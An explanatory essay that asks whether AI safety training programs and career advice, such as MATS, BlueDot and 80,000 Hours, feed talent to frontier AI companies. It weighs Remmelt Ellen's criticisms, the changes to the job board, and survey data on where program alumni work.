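# Do AI safety talent pipelines feed the companies building frontier AI?

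## How people move from AI safety programs to AI companies

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether people misuse the systems or lose control of them. The field is still small. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, chief executive of the training organization BlueDot Impact, estimated that two to three thousand people were working full time on "trying to make AI go well." Student groups, courses, fellowships and career advisers exist to raise that number, and people in the field call this sequence the talent pipeline.

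Some people who go through AI safety programs then work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Many of the people who run the programs worry about those models. Critics, notably Remmelt Ellen, therefore say the programs strengthen the companies they ought to restrain. Organizers reply that many of the jobs reduce risk.

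### From a student group to a first job

People usually start in a university group, where students discuss readings on AI risk, hear about programs to apply for, and meet others who already plan to work on the problem. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, funds these groups and finds mentors for their organizers. It began with 15 organizers a semester and now supports more than 100. People without a group nearby can take an online course instead. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge and now teaches free courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It has trained more than 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. Even at this early stage, the page for its *Technical AI Safety* course lists the safety teams of frontier AI companies among the places to go next, along with fellowships and technical policy work.

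The next step is a first research project, usually done in spare hours. SPAR, a remote program that Kairos runs, pairs participants with a mentor and a project for 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep studying or working. SPAR doesn't require research experience, though some projects need particular skills. Its mentors for spring 2026 included staff of Google DeepMind, the policy institute RAND and several universities. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for a 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people.

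After that, the stronger candidates try for a full-time fellowship. One of the best known is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit that pairs researchers with an experienced mentor for about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical projects. Fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% of those who apply get it. By the end, a fellow often has a paper, a mentor who can vouch for the work, and a few dozen acquaintances in the field. Career advisers use the term "career capital" for skills, contacts and credentials like these, which make a person more useful in later jobs.

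People heading for policy can instead apply to GovAI, a research center on AI governance, which took a record 74 fellows in 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which fellows do four months of safety research under Anthropic mentors. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows then joined the company full time to work on safety.

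A fellow who finishes one of the independent programs can work for roughly four kinds of employer: a nonprofit research group, a government institute, a university, or a frontier AI company. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects accounts of how people entered the field, including two from Harvard students who started in the same group and went to different kinds of employer. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, met the head of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, at one of its retreats, did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. Gabriel Wu joined the Harvard group as a freshman, when it was seven to ten people talking in a dining hall, then attended a research bootcamp, applied for an internship at Redwood and became the group's director. After some work with another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, Wu took a job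 on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal selected these stories, so they can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is, but they do show that a retreat or a friend's encouragement to apply can make a large difference to someone's career.

### The advisers and the funder

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Oxford students Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started in 2011, works alongside all these stages. Named for the number of hours in a typical career, it publishes career guides and a podcast, runs a job board with hundreds of vacancies, and gives free one-on-one advice. Its advisers review a person's options and, according to its *Personalised career advice* page, can also introduce them to hiring managers. By early 2026 it had advised over 7,500 people individually, and more than 3,000 had reported significantly changing their career plans because of its work. Since early 2025 it has put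 most of its effort into AI. It recommends many paths besides company jobs, and its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* links to reviews of careers in policy, security, advocacy and grantmaking as well as technical research.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization known until recently as Open Philanthropy, funds most of these programs. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and a large funder of MATS, BlueDot Impact and many university groups, and it gave Kairos $50 million for two years. It calls such grants capacity building, meaning work that increases the number and skill of people addressing a problem. The team that makes them gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal, who works on it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports total commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million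 in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026.

The programs have grown along with the money. MATS reported 446 fellows over four years in its call for summer 2026, and 631 in its call for winter 2027, which closed in September 2026. It has also moved to three cohorts a year, so the total should keep rising.

Bergal argues for spending on recruitment because it can multiply one person's contribution. Someone who does safety work for a whole career, and spends a little of that time persuading an equally talented friend to do the same, gives the field almost two careers instead of one. The benefit depends on the friend's work being useful, and recruitment multiplies harmful work just as much. Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm, for instance by giving influence to people who make the field worse, but judges that the benefits have very likely been larger.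 The short appendix on harms does not discuss what happens when AI companies hire the recruits.

### Why the paths meet at the companies

Pay is the most obvious reason people move to AI companies. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that studies advanced AI risks, lists a salary of £65,000 to £145,000 for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* in London. An Anthropic vacancy for which papers in machine learning or AI safety are an advantage offers £250,000 to £270,000 before equity. The jobs may not be equivalent, but the bottom of Anthropic's range is more than £100,000 above the top of the Institute's. Universities pay even less. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives ballpark figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoc and $1 million for an ordinary researcher at a frontier company. The gap exists even before people take permanent jobs.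 Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for its 2026 fellows, or about $16,700 a month. That is more than twice what MATS pays, though MATS also provides housing and meals.

Research access is another reason to move to a company. Direct access to the most capable models makes it easier to study how they behave, and 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives this as a main argument for company jobs. Insiders may have stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Fellowships do not provide all of this. MATS and Anthropic give their technical fellows similar computing budgets, around $15,000 a month, but even Anthropic's fellows mostly work with open-source models and public interfaces. Full access comes with employment, and almost only the companies offer it. One exception is the AI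 Security Institute, which promises recruits substantial computing resources and "priority access to top models", and had hired over 100 technical staff on those terms.

Mentors are probably the most direct link. MATS draws its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from nonprofits, so a fellow may spend three months doing research for someone who could later recommend them for a job. The testimonials on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page include several people mentored by Evan Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic. Of these, Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic afterwards and has since mentored MATS fellows herself. Johannes Treutlein went to a university research group for a doctorate and has been at Anthropic since 2024. Marius Hobbhahn founded the nonprofit Apollo Research, an idea Hubinger encouraged. So having a mentor from a company makes a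 company job easier to get, but it isn't the only outcome. The organizers clearly see it as a normal one, though. MATS has opened a longer residency for experienced researchers, and its list of suitable applicants includes "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab".

People also move from AI companies to safety organizations. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's policy research to found the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* page presents both as examples for current company staff to follow. Coefficient Giving is now trying to get more people to make this move. It has a project to find founders for new safety organizations, believes that many good candidates work at frontier companies, and encourages the groups it funds to budget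 for higher salaries.

### Capabilities work and safety work

The work these people do at a company matters more than which company employs them. People in the field distinguish capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or more widely sold, from safety work, whose main aim is to reduce the risk of serious harm. Some jobs are easy to classify. Under these definitions, an engineer who trains a larger model on more data and a salesperson both do capabilities work, while someone who protects a model's files from theft does safety work. 80,000 Hours judges that the "overwhelming majority" of roles at frontier companies probably accelerate AI progress, either directly through research or indirectly by making the company more successful.

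A job can satisfy both definitions, because one goes by effect and the other by aim. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To change this, developers have the model write several responses and ask people which they prefer. They use those preferences to train a second model that predicts how a person would rate any response, then adjust the original model so that its responses score higher. The adjusted model follows instructions, and if the raters favored caution, it also refuses some dangerous requests.

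Researchers widely count this as an alignment technique, part of the safety work that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It is also much of what turns a text predictor into a product a company can sell. Sales bring in investment, which pays for the next, more powerful model. 80,000 Hours grants that the technique has arguably sped up the whole field and left less time to deal with the risks. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree sharply about which research does. On the same page, it ranks capabilities work by how much it speeds up AI development, with building ever larger models at the top and fine-tuning finished ones lower down. By that ranking, a member of a safety team who makes a model more obedient might still hasten powerful AI, though less than a colleague who trains the model's successor. Judging whether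 a particular hire raises or reduces risk therefore requires knowing what the person's work made possible and who else would have done it, not just their job title.

### Three claims that run together

People who argue about the pipeline tend to slide between three claims:

- Many alumni of AI safety programs join frontier AI companies.
- Their joining speeds up AI development.
- The programs therefore do more harm than good.

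Anyone with a list of alumni and their employers can check the claim about numbers. The claim about speed is causal, so testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, since a company that loses one applicant may hire the next. Judging the claim about harm requires considering the alumni who went to governments and nonprofits, any risk that alumni at the companies reduced, and how bad a given amount of acceleration is. Many alumni could join AI companies without speeding up AI, if the companies would have filled the posts anyway. The programs could also speed AI up a little and still be worth having, or do harm without speeding it up, for example by improving a careless company's reputation.

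In the comments on Kairos's funding announcement, a reader asked how Kairos would make sure that its trainees did not help AI companies move faster. The organizer of a university group answered that safety is more neglected than capabilities work, so a program that accidentally trained one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth running. The reader was not satisfied and asked what would follow if AI progress at its current speed needed nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, adding that high salaries already attract plenty of people to capabilities work.

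If there are nine capabilities researchers and one safety researcher, training one more of each improves the ratio from 9:1 to 5:1, which is the organizer's point. But if companies cannot go faster without more safety staff, and can hire as many capabilities researchers as they like, the second safety researcher lets them expand from nine capabilities researchers to eighteen. The ratio returns to 9:1 in a workforce twice the original size. The organizer was defending the programs' overall value, while the questioner was asking about speed. They disagree about whether a shortage of safety staff holds the companies back, and neither offered evidence on that.

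## What the critics charge and how 80,000 Hours answers

Remmelt Ellen helped run AI Safety Camp, a part of the talent pipeline in which newcomers try out research in teams. Ellen's case against jobs at AI companies began with a fairly narrow complaint about the 80,000 Hours job board.

In spring 2023 the job board listed vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, and Ellen wrote to the staff that several had little to do with safety. OpenAI wanted an IT engineer to support its Macs and local network. Anthropic wanted a technical product manager to prototype new services, and a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" to work out and record the best ways to instruct a model. Yet the board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems.

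Ellen also objected that the board did not warn applicants. It carried Anthropic's description of itself as a safety and research company. It did not mention that OpenAI had pushed Google and others into a race, or that a group of safety researchers had already left OpenAI. Ellen guessed that more than half of the board's users knew little of this history, yet they could click straight through to an application.

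80,000 Hours took down one listing, for a software engineer on a team handling human data, and kept most of the others. In February 2024 Ellen made the complaint public and widened it. Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) argues that even people whom the companies hire for safety do more harm than good there. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.)

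Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original 80,000 Hours article on company jobs, disagreed. He replied to Ellen that a company job, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. The argument rests on career capital. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours had told readers that career capital usually matters more early in a career than the direct effect of the work, because junior staff have little effect of any kind. Ellen answered that the adviser might be wrong about the later benefits, whereas the company gets help with its products right away.

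80,000 Hours partly conceded the practical points. The job board's manager said that the company listings had linked to Hilton's article since June 2023, but that the links had accidentally disappeared a few weeks before Ellen's post. Staff restored the links and removed the prompt-engineering job, which they now thought fell below the board's standard.

### Four reasons against safety jobs

Ellen argues more broadly that safety teams can't catch up with AI development. Engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more outside systems, so a safety team must find general methods to contain a fast-growing number of interactions. Ellen points out that engineers in other industries make a machine safe by first narrowing what it is for, where it runs and who uses it, while AI companies want to sell general systems to everyone. Ellen considers a safety researcher's job nearly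 ceremonial if they can't narrow any of these things.

80,000 Hours draws the opposite conclusion from a similar worry. It considers the lack of alignment methods that will work on much more powerful systems one of the biggest sources of risk, so it wants more people working on such methods, including at the companies, where the tools are best. The two sides differ mainly on whether anyone can solve the problem. If general systems can't be controlled, a larger safety team only offers false reassurance, but if control is difficult yet possible, keeping good researchers away is harmful. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller later told the job board's manager that the board's choices depend on the assumption that control is possible, and that nobody has made a principled case for it. Another commenter replied that there are real proposals, such as using today's AI to help supervise its successors.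 Neither the proposals nor Miller's doubt settles whether control is possible.

Ellen's next reason is that safety research helps the companies build and sell products. Tools for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions also make it more useful, and a study of some dangerous ability may inspire a colleague to build it. 80,000 Hours accepts that this happens but thinks much alignment research is still worth doing. In 2023 80,000 Hours went further and offered reasons why faster progress might sometimes be good in itself:

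- People had a poor record of predicting which research would turn out to help safety, so some capabilities work might.
- If the more cautious companies moved quickly, less cautious ones might stay out.
- If AI development slowed while chip production kept growing, a later advance could exploit a large stock of unused computing power and arrive more abruptly. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

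Ellen found these arguments alarming, because staff at every leading company can make them about their rivals. OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT had done little to keep Google out. AI companies were also buying more chips than Nvidia could supply, which gave chipmakers a strong reason to expand production. The objection about chips is a good one, because the overhang argument depends on chip production growing at nearly the same rate with or without AI companies' orders, and those orders had become very large. When 80,000 Hours revised the article in 2024, it kept the arguments about cautious companies and chips but added a caveat to each. The first works only if some company is unusually responsible, and Sam Altman's plans for huge investments in computing undercut OpenAI's own use of the second.

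Competition can also change a job after someone has taken it. Ellen's examples are DeepMind's merger with Google Brain to do more commercial research, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times as capable as existing ones. A researcher who joined to work on safety may have to do something else or leave. Ellen adds that long hours among highly paid colleagues make it harder to think clearly about whether the work is safe.

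80,000 Hours concedes most of this. It warns that pay can make people stay longer than they think they should, that colleagues can change someone's views through social pressure alone, and that companies have nudged applicants for risk-reducing jobs toward other roles. It advises staff to keep friends outside the company, watch for changes in their duties and be ready to quit. The 2023 version suggested saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. This advice is sensible, but it relies on employees noticing that their judgment is shifting, and the shift itself may make that harder.

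Ellen's remaining reason is safety-washing, the use of visible safety work to look more responsible than one's conduct warrants. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic engineers, persuade politicians and win customers. Good research may serve this purpose better than bad research, so doing excellent work doesn't avoid the problem. One reader asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours was adding to the effect by lending the companies its credibility.

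The job board's manager replied in 2024 that listing a job doesn't mean endorsing the employer, and that a useful job can exist at an organization whose mission 80,000 Hours disagrees with. Critics thought readers would infer approval anyway, since 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good. One proposed splitting the board into a list of employers 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and a longer list of jobs that might be useful. The manager agreed that implied endorsement could be a problem and rewrote the disclaimers. But in November 2026, 80,000 Hours still showed Anthropic and OpenAI in the same list as nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

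### Refusing as a group

A common response to Ellen is that if worried people don't take these jobs, the companies will presumably hire people who are less worried, and it is hard to see how that helps. Ellen thinks this is a mistake because it considers only one person at a time. Although one person's protest achieves little, many people protesting together can change what is considered acceptable. If 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending the companies and explained that the companies had failed to put safety first, their community would learn that it might need to restrict those companies. Ellen would accept "less talented sketchy-looking people" taking the jobs in exchange for that clarity.

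One commenter on Ellen's post defended joining, even in capabilities roles. The commenter argued that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so if worried people stay away, the remaining staff will worry less. An engineer outside the safety team may also be more persuasive than a safety researcher, whom everyone expects to be concerned. Ellen replied that such hopes would be justified if insiders blew the whistle, but at that point knew of none who had. Within months, several senior safety staff resigned from OpenAI over a lack of support. 80,000 Hours cites them as an example of employees acting as a company's conscience. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, took the departures as a sign that safety-minded people could not do much good at OpenAI.

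80,000 Hours does not rely on the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, which it calls fairly weak. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent. On whether workers are replaceable, 80,000 Hours is therefore closer to Ellen than to many people who defend company jobs. Its position depends on being able to tell the risk-reducing jobs from the rest.

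One commenter doubted that a boycott of OpenAI's job listings would worry anyone there. Raemon, who had called for 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, agreed that the community had little bargaining power. Raemon cared more about how the listings affected the community's own thinking, which is close to Ellen's point about awareness. But if 80,000 Hours alone refused to list these jobs, it would send a mixed message while fellowships still recruit mentors from the same companies. Ellen's proposal asks the whole pipeline to change, so its benefits are hard to predict.

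### The argument about Anthropic's founders

In September 2025 Ellen applied the argument to Anthropic's founders. They had left OpenAI promising to put safety first, and people in AI safety responded by investing in the company and encouraging engineers to join. Ellen argues that the founders had already sped up AI development a great deal. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT. Several future founders also published the "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve as their size, training data and computing power increase. In Ellen's view, competitors learned from this work where to invest.

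Ellen draws much of the history from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In Hao's account, Amodei wanted to scale models quickly but delay their release, which would give OpenAI a lead. Ellen thinks the plan was to use that lead to make the models safe. OpenAI soon offered GPT-3 commercially, so much of the intended delay never happened. The founders' defenders say that someone else would have built such models soon anyway. Ellen replies that Google and Chinese companies did not invest heavily in them until ChatGPT succeeded, and guesses that without OpenAI, a similar product would have arrived at least a few years later.

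Ellen admits that this is a one-sided case and that others at OpenAI, such as Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, had leading roles. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead guesses that avoiding a hardware overhang did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. 80,000 Hours also credits Anthropic with setting a useful example in 2023 by adopting a "responsible scaling policy", which ties the development and release of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote similar policies. Ellen objects that such policies assume scaling can continue safely.

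The history is a poor guide to what a new fellow will do in a junior safety job. Anthropic's founders chose research directions and controlled large amounts of computing power, and few people who come through the pipeline will soon have that much authority. The history is more relevant to advisers, because people in AI safety recommended Anthropic largely on the basis of trust in its founders' intentions. If Ellen is even partly right, those founders sped up AI development despite their good intentions.

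### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours has changed its advice on company jobs considerably since Ellen's first emails, but its headline has stayed the same. In June 2023 it was already summarizing its advice as "it's complicated." It had asked 22 informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to jobs that advance capabilities, and it published 11 answers, which varied widely. 80,000 Hours itself thought that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful, but that many such jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm. It also thought it was sometimes right to recommend jobs that might do harm. It said OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety."

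Other users complained that the board listed some jobs for their direct benefit and others mainly for career capital, with no way to tell which was which. Yonatan Cale, a software developer, ran a Twitter poll in which about 55% of 140 voters said they hadn't known this and thought it mattered. Cale's followers aren't a random sample of job seekers, but 80,000 Hours accepted the criticism. It revised its explanations and planned to mark the organizations it recommended most highly and link to public discussion of each employer. By September 2023, Cale considered the problem mostly solved.

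OpenAI's reputation suffered over the next year. Its board fired Altman for alleged dishonesty and lost the struggle that followed, senior safety staff left, and the public learned that OpenAI had used departing employees' equity to make them sign agreements not to criticize it. 80,000 Hours revised its advice in August 2024, calling it "pretty reasonable" to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up the most powerful AI, while allowing exceptions. In 2023 it had warned readers off marketing, fundraising and some technical work unless they felt "awesome" about the company. It now extended the warning to product, design, sales, human resources and operations, which covers the product manager's job that Ellen had complained about and probably the IT job.

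The job board had recently tightened its rules for OpenAI when Raemon called for the company's complete removal in July 2024. The board's manager replied that it now listed only information security and direct safety jobs there. The manager argued that even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking, so a security engineer could do good without trusting the leadership. Raemon was more worried about jobs that OpenAI merely called alignment, and saw little reason to trust the job descriptions of a company that had broken promises before. The manager said two things would count against listing a team: publishing no relevant safety research for about a year, or dropping safety from its stated goals. These are useful tests, but a team could pass both while spending most of its time on products. Ellen noted that it had taken the collapse of OpenAI's main safety team to bring about the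 tighter rules, and that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

80,000 Hours later added a blunter note to the board's OpenAI entry, saying that it did "not recommend almost any roles" there and was confident only about safety and security work. The manager later told Miller that the board had a general policy against listing capabilities jobs at frontier companies. The manager said the board also would not list a job it thought harmful in the hope that one of its readers would do less damage in the role than someone else.

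Meanwhile 80,000 Hours was shifting toward AI, as it had announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The strategy it published in May 2026 includes headhunting and sets no separate policy for AI companies. In July its job board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, as *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains. The board's manager described the situation as close to "all-hands-on-deck." The board still lists junior jobs in those fields, largely because they build skills that people could later use in AI. The manager promised to make this reasoning clearer to users. In August Cale wrote that the board had become misleading again.

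Ellen has won most of the narrower points. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours labeled its listings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as safety, policy and security jobs only. It described each company as a "frontier AI research and product company", without the wording Ellen had disliked. It only partly met the request for warnings, adding a clear one to the OpenAI entry but none to the one-line descriptions in the main list. It also still lists policy jobs, though Ellen suspects that company policy staff mostly lobby against real restrictions.

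80,000 Hours has not accepted the larger demand to stop sending people to these companies. The same list showed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 95 in all, compared with 11 at Apollo Research and 5 at Redwood. The companies have so many listings partly because they are hiring fast, but someone browsing for safety work will still see many jobs at them.

### Career capital when time is short

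Hilton's defense of non-safety jobs may also have weakened. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd said that career capital counts for somewhat less now that powerful AI may be near, because people have fewer years to use it. Todd still thinks it is worth having. Someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up for that year in roughly five years, and Todd advises most people to plan at least that far ahead.

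That calculation leaves out any harm done during the year of training. If someone spends it helping a company build stronger models, their later safety work has to make up for the harm as well as the lost time. Suppose the harm cancels half a year of good work. At a 20% gain, breaking even then takes seven and a half years instead of five, which is a long time for someone who expects transformative AI within the decade. The objection applies less to safety jobs at the companies, since those are supposed to be useful from the start.

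Coefficient Giving has said less to defend itself than 80,000 Hours has, and Bergal's short discussion of harms leaves out recruits who go to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder, wrote an article that 80,000 Hours recommends on how AI companies can reduce risk. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2023 Ellen urged 80,000 Hours to be wary of career advice from researchers funded by technology companies. Karnofsky's connection is through marriage, not research funding, and it doesn't make the advice wrong, but people who use only the job board are unlikely to learn of it.

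## Where program alumni work

About one in twenty alumni of the larger AI safety fellowships work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, according to the best public estimate. There is no similar figure for alumni on the safety teams, who may well be more numerous, and nobody has published a full count of AI safety alumni at these companies.

### Alumni outside the safety teams

In 2025, Christopher Clay went through the online profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, chosen because they could lead straight to a job. About a third of the profiles came from MATS and just under a fifth from GovAI. The rest came from other programs, including the ERA research fellowship and Tarbell, which trains journalists to cover AI. Clay judged that around 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When a reader asked how many had gone to the companies creating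 the risks, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at those companies outside explicit safety teams.

That is a small share, but Clay worked quickly and asked readers to treat the results as a rough indication. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and, without a formal definition, relied on personal judgment to decide who counted as working in safety. Some of the profiles belonged to people who were still in a fellowship and had not yet moved on to their next position.

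The larger problem is that Clay could find only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay guessed was a third to a half of them. One reader noticed that MATS claimed 446 fellows while Clay had found 218, and suspected that many of the others had left the field and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. If so, the 80% is too high. Alumni on capabilities teams might leave it off for the same reason, which would make the 4.5% too low. But senior safety researchers may also leave it off, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

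Pooling nine programs also hides differences between them. Few people train as journalists or policy researchers in order to build models, so the technical programs probably account for most of the 30. If all 30 had come from MATS, they would make up 14% of the MATS profiles, three times the average. Clay offered to look at the numbers again but has not published a breakdown by program or company.

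### What MATS has asked its alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (control means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if its aims are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities."

The two alignment groups add up to 78% of respondents, or 56 people. The 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, so there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. The true share working in alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of those 85 did, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. People who have stayed in a field are usually more willing to answer questions about it, so the true share was probably below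 78%.

The published share of MATS alumni working in capabilities represents only one person. MATS originally listed five, then corrected the number to three because the other two had not finished the program in the period the survey covered. Two of the remaining three replied too late to be included in the statistics. Adding the late replies would raise the share to about 4%. The two people MATS removed are still relevant to whether the program trains capabilities staff, whichever year they attended.

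Two of the three described their work as pretraining at Anthropic, although one of them combined it with alignment. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, is a clear case of capabilities work. The third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work. Respondents chose their own category, so someone else with the same job might have chosen differently.

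Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, said elsewhere in 2024 that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on capabilities. He added that one of them had joined a company's capabilities team and moved to safety projects as soon as possible. The samples are small enough that one or two people could explain the gap between 1.4% and 3.7%.

These figures are dated, because the 157 alumni equal only about a quarter of the 631 fellows MATS had reported by its latest call, and most of the others arrived after AI companies had grown much larger. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another notice for the same round, and again in its autumn call, MATS applied both figures only to alumni who graduated before 2025. The 80% includes safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as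 well as people at nonprofits, so it can't show how many alumni the companies have hired.

An unsigned web analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey is too unreliable to fill this gap. The analyst puts 50% to 100% of each cohort in a "frontier lab" column but does not define the column. Some cohorts have as few as four respondents, and alumni chose whether to respond. In one cohort of 18, the analyst puts 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier companies, which is possible only if nearly everyone was counted in both categories.

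### Programs that publish less

Anthropic's fellowship is the exception, since the company has said that over 35% of past fellows joined it full time to work on safety. That very high rate is little evidence about the independent programs. Anthropic has not said where the other fellows went or whether those it hired stayed in safety work.

There are no comparable figures for the share of alumni at each company and in each role for SPAR, BlueDot Impact, the university groups or ARENA, a bootcamp that teaches the engineering skills used in safety research. GovAI names some of its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many people went to each. These gaps are serious because the early stages of the pipeline reach far more people than the fellowships do. BlueDot alone has trained more than 10,000. If 1% of them took capabilities jobs, that would be more than 100 people, over three times Clay's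 estimate for all nine fellowships. But many of them might have been engineers at AI companies before they took a course, and a list of employers wouldn't show which ones.

### Who counts as feeding the companies

Even with a complete list, critics and organizers could disagree because they count different people. Suppose 20 out of 100 alumni work at frontier companies, with 15 on safety teams, three training models, and two in recruitment and legal affairs. The total of five outside safety teams roughly matches Clay's 4.5%, but the other numbers are invented.

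| Who counts | Alumni out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Staff doing capabilities work | 3 |
| All staff outside safety teams | 5 |
| Everyone who works there | 20 |

An organizer could truthfully cite the 3% of alumni who do capabilities work, while a critic could cite the 20% who work for the companies. The widest count fits Ellen's argument that safety staff also help the companies sell products and look responsible. 80,000 Hours would want something close to the narrowest count. The middle count is easier to collect but doesn't match either position very well, because it could include a security engineer who reduces risk and leave out a safety team member whose work mostly makes the product more useful.

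Clay's figures set only a loose upper limit on the share of alumni who work at frontier companies in any role. If 80% of alumni work in safety and more than half of those are at nonprofits, fewer than 40% do safety work elsewhere. Adding the 4.5% who work at frontier companies outside safety teams puts the limit just under 45%. The real share is surely much lower, because governments, universities and other employers also hire some of these alumni. Still, a range of 4.5% to 45% is too wide to support a claim that the companies take most of the talent or hardly any of it.

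### Whether programs change where people go

Knowing where alumni work isn't enough to determine the programs' effect, which depends on what alumni would have done otherwise. Someone on a company's safety team might have gone into finance without the program, in which case the program gave the company an extra employee. Another might have joined the same company to build models, in which case the program moved them into safety work. A third might have ended up in the same job anyway.

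Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, is close to the first case. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Nanda recalls expecting to go into finance and nearly accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours had led to introductions to people in the field, some of whom did experimental work at AI companies. Nanda then spent a year on safety internships and took a job at Anthropic. But Nanda also lists a summer program, friends from a university group and online reading that began at age 14 as influences, so it is hard to say how responsible any one organization is.

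Bergal's article also reports a larger survey from 2023, in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents had no list to choose from. A program or organization that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding appeared in 60% of the answers. Respondents most often named university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%), and 12% named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Only six people, or 2%, named MATS, though the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new.

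The 60% figure is probably too high as a measure of how people entered the field. Coefficient Giving recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through the organizations whose influence it was measuring. It also ran the survey itself, which may have reminded people of the programs it funds. Bergal points out both problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

Also, nearly everyone in the sample had already entered the field or was close to doing so. Someone who attended a university group for a year and then became a doctor would not have been asked. The survey can therefore show that many people in the field credit the programs, but not how often a program changes a participant's career. The published results also don't separate employees of AI companies from other respondents. A person who says a university group changed their career might mean that it led them to Anthropic, to a government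 institute, or away from a job at OpenAI.

MATS alumni gave similar credit to their program. Of those who answered about their progress through job applications, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, and only 8% said it had not contributed. One respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, hoping to do useful alignment work and build career capital and savings. This is the kind of move from university to company that Ellen worries about, although the job was in safety. The published answer doesn't include what the respondent would have done without MATS.

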